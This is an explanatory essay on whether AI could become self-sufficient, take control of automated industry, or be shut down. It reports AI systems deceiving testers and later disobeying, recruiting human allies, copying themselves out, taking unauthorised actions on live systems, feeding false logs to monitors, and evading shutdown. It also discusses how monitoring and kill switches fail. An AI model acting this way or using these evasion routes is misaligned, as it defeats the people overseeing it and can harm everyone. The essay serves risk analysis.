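No robot yet meets the condition that would set off such a surge. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released what Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the company's most capable model for controlling robots. The company had tried it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. EconoTimes'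 *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the success rate as 96 per cent. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the time they took or the speed of the line. At 96 per cent, a robot that made a thousand picks in a shift would leave forty mistakes for somebody else to fix.

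A broader test came out two weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes for each task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, which is close to real factory work. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine. The laundry result is relevant to industry because repair work involves many awkward and floppy objects, such as hoses, cables and seals.

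These systems are improving quickly. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, scores systems by their odds of beating an older reference system. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Odds can exaggerate progress, but other results also improved substantially over the same three months. On the five benchmarks that the firm has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of any system designed for robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes one of them using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph, with very good results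 on the fifth try. But Playground also finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Manufacturers are moving more cautiously. Volvo has begun training humanoid robots for repetitive and tiring jobs at its Belgian plant and wants them in production by mid-2027 (Guyot, 2026, *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*). Robots already help to build robots at one European factory (Koetsier, 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*). Robot arms have done some of this work for years, and a factory where robots help is still far from one that needs no people.

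Robots would also need to understand their surroundings, not just handle objects well. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) describe putting Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot in December. The models often misread their surroundings, and the smallest one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use, but the same models handled written descriptions of the situations almost perfectly. The paper also collects old forecasts. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020.

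The record of earlier forecasts is a reason to distrust any predicted date for a general-purpose robot, including the production estimate's end of 2027. That record is weaker evidence than it would have been a year ago, because a system can now work out an unfamiliar task from a few practice runs, and none could when those forecasts were made.

### What keeps a data centre running

An AI first needs working computers, and a great many people keep them running. The chips in an AI data centre come mostly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC makes them with lithography machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. The silicon wafers begin as very pure quartz from specialised mines. The data centre also needs transformers, switchgear, pumps and cooling equipment, all of which need copper, steel and spare parts. It depends on a power station that runs continuously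 and needs its own fuel and repair crews.

Even with everyone at work, the supply chain is under strain. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency said that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and local votes have stopped projects elsewhere. Unlimited money would ease some of these shortages, but data centre companies, which have a great deal of money and are the most eager to grow quickly, are still on course to take several years to double their electricity use.

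If everyone stopped working tonight, power would probably be the first thing a data centre lost. Without operators to constantly match supply to demand and crews to clear faults, large parts of the grid would probably fail within days. Backup generators commonly have fuel for a day or two. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, until a pump failed, a filter clogged or a breaker tripped and nobody reset it. The chips would outlast this equipment. If one in ten working chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. A typical data centre might run for days, an unusually well-equipped one for weeks or months, and one with capable repair robots and a stock of parts for some years. These are rough guesses based on the order in which things would break, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that AI can't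 yet survive without people.

Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping them powered. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge. An AI that learned quickly could also work some of it out by reading the textbooks and experimenting.

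Cotra's reply is convincing for chip factories, which get plenty of money and attention, but less convincing for the many small suppliers they depend on. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and workers who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. A machine might do 99 per cent of such a job, but someone still has to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example, to do the other 1 per cent. Cotra and Lee both guess that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, count the people in it, and track how the number changes.

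### Whether AI could do its own research

A self-sufficient industry would also need to solve new problems, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that AI can keep doing this without people. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026), he accepts that AI systems can improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own programming tools and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But Klainerman argues that none of this comes close to a process that keeps improving general intelligence by itself, and he expects that, for the foreseeable future, major advances that need new ideas will still come from people.

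Klainerman draws an analogy with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. Reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present. Similarly, he thinks improving one component of an AI under human direction is radically different from setting up a process that needs no direction.

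Human involvement in AI development is shrinking quickly at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. These figures don't refute Klainerman, because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people supervised the work. He says nobody has shown that such supervision is unnecessary. But the figures make "the foreseeable future" look like a risky forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he did not expect fully automated AI research in 2026. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration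 with a model well behind the best.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a cleaner test, which is whether the work would continue if all the people were removed. She calls a field's machines *adequate* if they could make any progress alone, however slowly. Farm machinery is not adequate in this sense, since tractors grow nothing without farmers. Earlier in 2026 she thought, though she was not certain, that AI systems were not yet adequate for AI research either, and that teams of AI agents without people would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected them to become adequate within a couple of years. By this test, Klainerman was probably right about the present, and the disagreement is about the next few years.

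The analogy with life also has a weakness, which is that nobody has to build an automated economy from scratch. Chemists have to get a whole cell working before it can do anything by itself, but companies already have working research teams and supply chains, and can replace the people in them one task at a time while everything keeps running.

If anything, the analogy applies better to the physical side of the argument. An automated mine, chip factory and power grid might each work well while people handle the problems between them, but fail when they depend only on one another. Nobody has tested this, and a test would be expensive. But industrial expansion doesn't require AI to discover anything like a new paradigm in physics. Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes existing production methods.

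### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Yamakawa (2024) made a similar distinction two years earlier, arguing that the ability to exist and maintain oneself in the physical world is fundamentally different from intelligence. He also considered which technologies an AI would need for it. He used a language model for part of the analysis, which suggested that running AI systems in space might speed up their development, but this is too little evidence to support a forecast.

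Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

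Little of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast factories can turn out robots. Lee doubts that a suitable prototype will exist any time soon, but thinks that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Growing from about 100,000 robots to 100 million in ten years means doubling every year, and growing to a billion in twenty years means doubling every year and a half. These rates are close to Forethought's range.

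Lee's main worry is repair. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has to keep going back to the factory. Such repairs could take up much of the robots' labour. For example, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does 140 hours of work a week. If making, delivering and fitting a new motor took 35 hours of robot labour, a quarter of all the robots' work would go on replacing elbow motors. Lee also points to Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited them six years before the debate. They worked, but they hadn't spread that widely, perhaps because of maintenance costs and thin profits.

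Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. The results from autumn 2026 support her view, since general-purpose language models took the lead in robot control without any change in the hardware, but they don't show how long parts such as elbows last. Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind, even if their hands were poor. That has not happened so far.

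The number of robots may matter less than either of them suggests. A large part of the human workforce grows food, teaches children, cares for the sick and sells things to other people, and an AI with no use for people would need none of that. If tens of millions of workers sustain AI today, tens of millions of robots with the same abilities could in principle replace them. Starting from 10 million robots, that would take two or three doublings, instead of the eight needed to match the whole human workforce. Self-sufficiency could then come only a few years after truly capable robots. But this depends on the robots having the same abilities as the workers they replace, and Lee's remaining 1 per cent of each job is the part that robots do worst.

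### Killing people too early

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would destroy itself, since its power would fail within days and nobody would be left to restore it. Cotra accepts this, writing that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". An AI that plans to survive would therefore have to wait until machines could run everything it depends on. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that wrongly believes it is ready, or to one with a goal it can reach without surviving. The incidents of reckless behavior by AI models are a reason not to assume that an AI would plan well.

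The usual reply is that a misaligned AI would cooperate until it no longer needed people. Much of the progress toward that point would require no plotting, because an AI would help make itself independent just by doing its job well. Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because automation is faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

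Commercial incentives might not lead to full automation, though. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest, because a machine to do the remainder would cost more than the wage. An AI that wanted independence would have to get somebody to pay for machines that made no business sense, such as a robot to inspect one remote substation twice a year. Such investments would be a warning sign to anyone monitoring for them. Cotra similarly suggests that people could watch for an AI taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency. If capable robots became very cheap, however, companies would have a business reason to automate the remaining work too, and these investments would no longer stand out.

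Waiting is also risky for the AI. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that planned to wait ten years would be retired long before the ten years were up. Waiting makes sense only if its successors share its goals or it can keep a copy of itself running somewhere. Otherwise, it would have reason to act early, while it was weak and still needed people, or not to act at all. For now, this weakens the argument that an AI could wait until it no longer needed people. The objection would carry less weight if AI systems came to lead most of the work of training their successors, because they might then be able to pass on their goals.

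Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and keep control, while they still depended on humans for important physical tasks. The self-destruction objection therefore suggests that extinction would be delayed, but not that takeover would be. An AI that needs 30 million workers has a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers, doctors and others who support them, but this group could leave out most of humanity. In practice, the AI would also have a reason to feed the workers' families, because it would be difficult to get good work from people whose families were starving.

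As long as AI depends on tens of millions of people, they could stop it by refusing to work. But they are scattered across many countries and industries, and most do not know they are part of an AI supply chain. The power stations that supply data centres also supply hospitals and homes, so a strike that cut power to the data centres would hurt the strikers first. Still, so many people would be hard to replace or coerce. Cotra points out that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a small group of people who were willing to help or could be forced to.

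Skilled workers might lose their leverage even earlier. Cotra and Lee both discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions, watches people through cameras and tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee hopes nobody would put up with it, but he thinks it could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. At that point a chip factory would no longer need an engineer with twenty years' experience, because any willing person with steady hands could do the job. Threatening to quit would then give the engineer little leverage.

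Being able to survive without people also doesn't mean an AI would gain from losing them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes *adequacy*, when the machines could carry on alone, from *parity*, when losing the machines would slow a field more than losing all the people, and *supremacy*, when the field would do better with no people in it. If an AI supply chain was only just adequate, its output would collapse without people. An AI that already had secure control would therefore do better to keep its human workers until something closer to supremacy. If it feared that they might take control back, it might accept the collapse and kill them sooner. People could therefore be in more danger during this period if they still had some power to resist.

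## How people could lose control of industry

As long as industry needs people, people have some power to stop it. The extinction argument requires them to lose that power, or fail to use it, before the machines do irreversible harm. Researchers describe three ways this could happen. A misaligned AI might behave well until it controlled enough factories, robots and weapons to ignore its orders. People might gradually lose influence as companies and governments stopped needing their work. Competing companies and countries might also expand industry beyond what is safe, without any person or machine intending harm.

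### An AI that waits

A takeover by a patient AI would go roughly as follows:

1. Developers train an AI whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and their tests fail to reveal it.
2. The AI is too weak to win a fight with people, so it obeys them and does its work well.
3. Companies put it in charge of factories and robots because it runs them better than human managers do. Armies give it weapons for similar reasons.
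4. People come to depend on it, and it uses its position to make itself harder to remove.
5. Once people can no longer undo these decisions, it stops obeying.

Step 3 doesn't require trickery, because a manufacturer that refuses to let AI run its plants may lose business to one that agrees, and a general who insists that people approve every drone strike may lose to an enemy who doesn't. Handing over control could also become hard to reverse long before the AI disobeys anyone. If an AI has run a country's steelworks for ten years, the engineers who once ran them will have retired or found other work, and the government would have to accept much lower output for some time if it took the plants back.

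Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this kind of takeover in general terms in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. In his version, AIs could win by numbers, without being cleverer than people. Training a large AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That equals roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would spread through the economy and might come to operate cars, robots and military drones. They would mostly behave themselves until they saw a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolt mostly do.

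The AIs would also need somewhere to build up their strength that people could not easily raid. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies, with money, threats or a promise of good treatment later, and have them buy land and rent servers. Humans would officially own the site, so the authorities would have trouble recognising the danger. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people start fighting quite suddenly.

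Karnofsky assumes that AIs would want to do this and would cooperate with one another. If AIs from rival companies had different goals, some might achieve theirs better by reporting the plot.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues place a similar takeover in a race between the United States and China. Critch and Tsimerman note that the outcome depends on a decision near the end of 2027, after researchers at the leading American company find evidence that its best AI is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps using the AI because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, which becomes a government adviser. To stay ahead of China, the government sets up special economic zones where the AI can build robot factories quickly. The AI turns on people only when robots can run the economy without them. In the other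 ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies more on secrecy. It copies itself out of the company that made it, earns money, and works through people who often don't know what they are working for. It then causes a disaster that leaves the world short of workers, so companies and governments turn to AI and robots to do the work.

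*AI 2027* is the better guide of the two stories to how an AI might take control of industry. A few thousand rented chips might escape notice, but millions of robots and the power stations to run them would not. An AI trying to become self-sufficient would therefore have to do most of its building in public, with permits and other people's money. It would need officials to misjudge its goals, which is easier to imagine than officials failing to notice construction on that scale.

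### What is known of present systems

No present system could carry out such a plan. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts published in February, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Before that could happen, AI would have to get much better at making long-term plans, acting in secret, getting around human supervision, breaking into systems that matter in the real world and stopping people from switching it off.

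The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 came after that report. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, a badly configured test environment had let Anthropic's models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet during tests. The model, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

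A model willing to break into a company's computers to finish its current task is dangerous, but doing so exposes it. A patient model, waiting for a better opportunity, would leave no incidents to study. To rule out a patient model, a developer has to show either that the model has no hidden goals or that it could not act on them.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also relies on safeguards such as monitoring. It considers these likely to prevent a catastrophe if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain situations. If the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, as it would be in an AI that was biding its time, Anthropic rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to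 work.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, the evaluation group where Cotra works, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

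The limited capability of the July 2026 models is a good reason to think they won't take over, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2028. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it much more information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help to shape its successors would have more reason to wait before trying to take over.

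Better measurements would help, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra (writing in a personal capacity) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Regular assessments of a whole company are already possible, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls them much more promising than the usual check on a single model at its public release.

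### Whether seizing control would pay

Some critics argue that if AI systems gradually became capable enough to rebel, and many different systems were in use, an AI would do better by trading than by rebelling. Rebellion would be risky, because the AI might have to defeat other AIs as well as people. It might also be unnecessary, because AIs that worked faster and better than people could sell their labour, buy land and shares, and end up with most of the world's wealth without breaking the law.

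AIs might even want to protect human property, since every AI will one day be obsolete and would want newer AIs to respect what it owns. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although the old could hardly fight back. If they did, younger people would wonder whether their own savings would be taken later.

This argument is good for as long as no group of AIs could be sure of winning. It's less reassuring after that, because an AI could obey the law until nobody could punish it for breaking it. AIs that could trust one another might also agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's. European settlers in many colonies similarly upheld one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. The comparison with the old has the same weakness, because young people expect to grow old but no AI expects to become human. A rule that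 protected obsolete AIs therefore wouldn't need to protect people.

An AI might not be able to get rich lawfully. At present, the company that owns an AI keeps whatever the AI earns, and if the AI demanded a share, the company could try to train a cheaper competitor. An AI with goals of its own might therefore have more to gain from rebellion than the argument assumes, unless the law let it own property.

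If AIs did obey the law and grow rich, people could still do very well, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy might make everyone wealthier than they are now. But people would then live on dividends, pensions and state payments, in an economy that no longer depended on them.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of industry without any AI plotting against them. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems would stop working without people's participation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without that participation.

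The process begins in the economy. For over a century, workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies that replace workers with AI, or let AI make decisions without close supervision, will tend to outcompete those that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses turn to other customers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task, so workers would be doing better than ever until just before they lost their bargaining power.

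Governments then come to need their citizens less. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on work by the historian Charles Tilly, who traced much of the growth of responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. States funded by oil can be less responsive to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. Drones have no such ties, and with AI surveillance a government might be able to break up a protest movement before it started.

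In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop making necessities that few people can afford. Entertainment might be almost free while food is a luxury. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, but they explain how people would lose influence in far more detail than how everyone would die.

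As a remedy, governments could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They're right that it would move the problem from the economy to politics, but that might still be an improvement. A payment written into a constitution while voters still had power would be harder to remove than one a government granted later as a favour.

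The most serious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, so resistance could begin before the harm arrives. A bank can fail simply because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone has built such AI. The reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is consistent with his argument, since politicians were discussing legislation within days of a warning about something that had not happened.

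Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would keep people from noticing and stopping the process by using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But the tobacco companies eventually lost in many countries. Campaigners won smoking bans, higher taxes and large court settlements, though this took a long time, and they had votes, incomes and access to the courts throughout.

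The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If people resist while employers and governments still need them, they have a good chance of keeping some control, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect them to try. If rising wages keep them content until AI can do nearly everything, they may start resisting too late. Jedlička also does not claim that resistance would turn out well. He expects events to branch, reverse or change abruptly, and a frightened government might give its AI systems more power during a violent conflict over AI.

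### Expansion without any intent to harm

Industry could also outgrow its safe limits even if every AI did what its owner asked. Suppose ten countries each run a tenth of the world's industry, and heat and pollution from that industry have begun to damage harvests everywhere. A country that doubles its industry gets all the extra output, and the military strength that comes with it, but suffers only about a tenth of the extra damage. If it holds back while the other nine expand, it gains nothing and suffers nearly as much damage as if it had expanded too. Each country therefore has a reason to keep building, although all ten would be better off if they stopped together.

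Countries have solved problems like this before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement worked. But it came 13 years after scientists first warned of the danger, and industry found substitutes at a reasonable cost. Fast growth would leave much less time. If industry doubles every year, a government that becomes alarmed when industry reaches a quarter of the dangerous size has two years to negotiate a treaty and enforce it.

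AI companies are already under similar pressure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic's revised safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei said the change was necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic can do far more to raise standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier. That may well be true, but every company in a race can give itself a similar reason to keep up. Companies can still resist the pressure. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents.

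Critch and Tsimerman's story of solar panels replacing farmland is an example of what they call "unintentional omnicide", in which everyone dies but nobody intended to kill. Their other four categories are for killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. A story that fits more than one of the five categories goes in the first that applies. A war meant to kill one country's population that ended up killing everyone would count as intentional. The classification covers every possible case, which makes it useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show that any of the cases is likely.

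It also groups together different ways of losing control. An AI that seized power on purpose and built over the world's farms without caring whether anyone starved would be in the same category as a market that replaced wheat with solar panels. A law against robots owning farmland might prevent the market outcome, but it would not stop an AI that already commanded the army.

The solar-panel story depends on politics as much as on profit. People befriend their robots, many of which argue that they are sentient, as their makers trained them to do. Politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. Some countries then let robots stand for office, or ban people from owning the most intelligent ones. The robots that join the workforce pledge to give their earnings to charity. Before long, people are a minority of the electorate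 and no longer have enough votes to save the farms.

The weakest step is people giving robots the vote. A factory can make a million new robots in a year, so this would hand control of every future election to whoever ran the factories. People could accept that robots feel pain, and protect them from cruelty, without letting them vote.

Automated industry also plays a part in two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories of intentional killing. In one, robots make countries so self-sufficient that they trade less and have less to lose from war. Their leaders program fleets of drones to attack automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines, and each counterattack crosses another line. In the other, robotics companies no longer need outside suppliers by 2029, and some end up in armed conflict with their governments. Self-sufficient industry might therefore make a catastrophic war more likely long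 before it grew large enough to damage the planet.

### Permits, courts and voters

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, thinks ordinary politics would get in the way of the factories. *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, which he wrote for the Australian Human Rights Institute in September 2026, ranks Bostrom's paperclip factories as roughly the second least probable of five scenarios. Walsh says the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that an AI trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and that even if it got permission, it would face a public outcry, lawsuits from interest groups, and environmental activists blocking the bulldozers.

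American voters soon provided some evidence for this. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. They didn't have to believe that AI might kill everyone to obstruct it, and some of the richest companies in the world couldn't change their minds.

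The votes show that people can block particular projects in particular places, but not that they can limit how much is built overall. A company that loses a vote in one town can try the next, or another country, and it needs approval in only a few places. The data centre industry as a whole is still growing fast. An automated industry would be even less tied to places with many voters, since it could build in deserts and wouldn't need a local workforce.

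Governments can also override local objections when they think the stakes are high enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments into adopting AI quickly, and the special economic zones in *AI 2027* are a fictional example of how governments might remove obstacles to this. A mild real example is President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which told US agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and make federal land available for them. A government that believed it was about to lose a war would probably go much further.

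People regularly use intelligence to get power, though Walsh is right that the two aren't the same. An AI that made money could pay for lawyers, lobbyists and advertising, as property developers do. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs get land through human allies, so a person would be named on the planning application. Courts and protesters would be a real obstacle to one AI acting alone in the next few years, but much less of one to an AI that a government wanted to help.

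The institutions that Walsh relies on would do least against an expansion that nobody intends to be harmful, because they would be approving it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the solar panels don't have to break any planning rules. Landowners lease their fields to whoever pays most, and officials allow it. Planning law mostly considers one project at a time, and a single solar farm or robot factory does little harm to the world's food supply or temperature. A court could enforce a limit on the total only if legislators had already passed one, and no town can vote on how much heat industry elsewhere may release.

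## Whether the system could be shut down

If permits, courts and voters failed to limit an industrial expansion, people could still try to switch off the AI running it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016). Today, shutdown could also mean disconnecting an AI's chips or networks, or withdrawing its permission to run.

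### "Just turn it off"

A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy fairly quickly, but the sites that run AI on an industrial scale are hard to move or hide. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, substations, a grid connection and often several layers of regulatory approval. Anyone looking for such a site could follow the power lines to it. The chips it uses come from very few factories.

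An AI might avoid deletion by copying itself to other computers, but this would not preserve its computing power. Running the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky describes would require the computers that trained the model. If the AI moved from a million chips to 10,000 stolen ones, it could run only 1 per cent as many copies. That might still be several million, enough to do a great deal of harm, but an industrial expansion that relied on the original copies as managers would suddenly lose 99 per cent of them.

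This argument is stronger for an AI that is running an industry than for one that only needs to survive. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a model takes less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

For a shutdown to work, five things have to hold:

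1. People notice the danger in time.
2. They know which systems to stop and where those systems are running.
3. Somebody has the authority to order a shutdown, and whoever controls the switches obeys.
4. The people in charge accept the cost.
5. The shutdown reaches every copy that could carry on or rebuild.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems. Their engineers can decide in advance which readings should trigger a shutdown and which valves should close. A capable AI might hide from its monitors or start up again elsewhere, which a chemical reaction cannot do. If each of the five conditions had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 59 per cent. With a capable AI the chances would not be independent, because it could deceive or threaten the people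 involved at several points. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard the failure of several safeguards at once as something a hostile AI would try to bring about, rather than as very bad luck.

### From one data centre to a whole economy

A dangerous AI is easiest to shut down when it runs in one known data centre. Colgan and colleagues rank the responses from the most precise to the bluntest. Staff can monitor the system more closely, cut its network access and cancel its passwords, or shut down the model. If that fails, the operator can switch off the data centre, the authorities can force network companies to disconnect it, and finally the utility can cut its electricity.

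Shutdown can fail even in this case. In one example, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks. The developer can't shut the AI down because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version, and nobody has a complete list of the passwords the AI has created for itself.

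Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut power to data centres. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting the power might not stop an AI immediately, since in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Enough fuel on site for a day or two might give an AI time to copy itself elsewhere.

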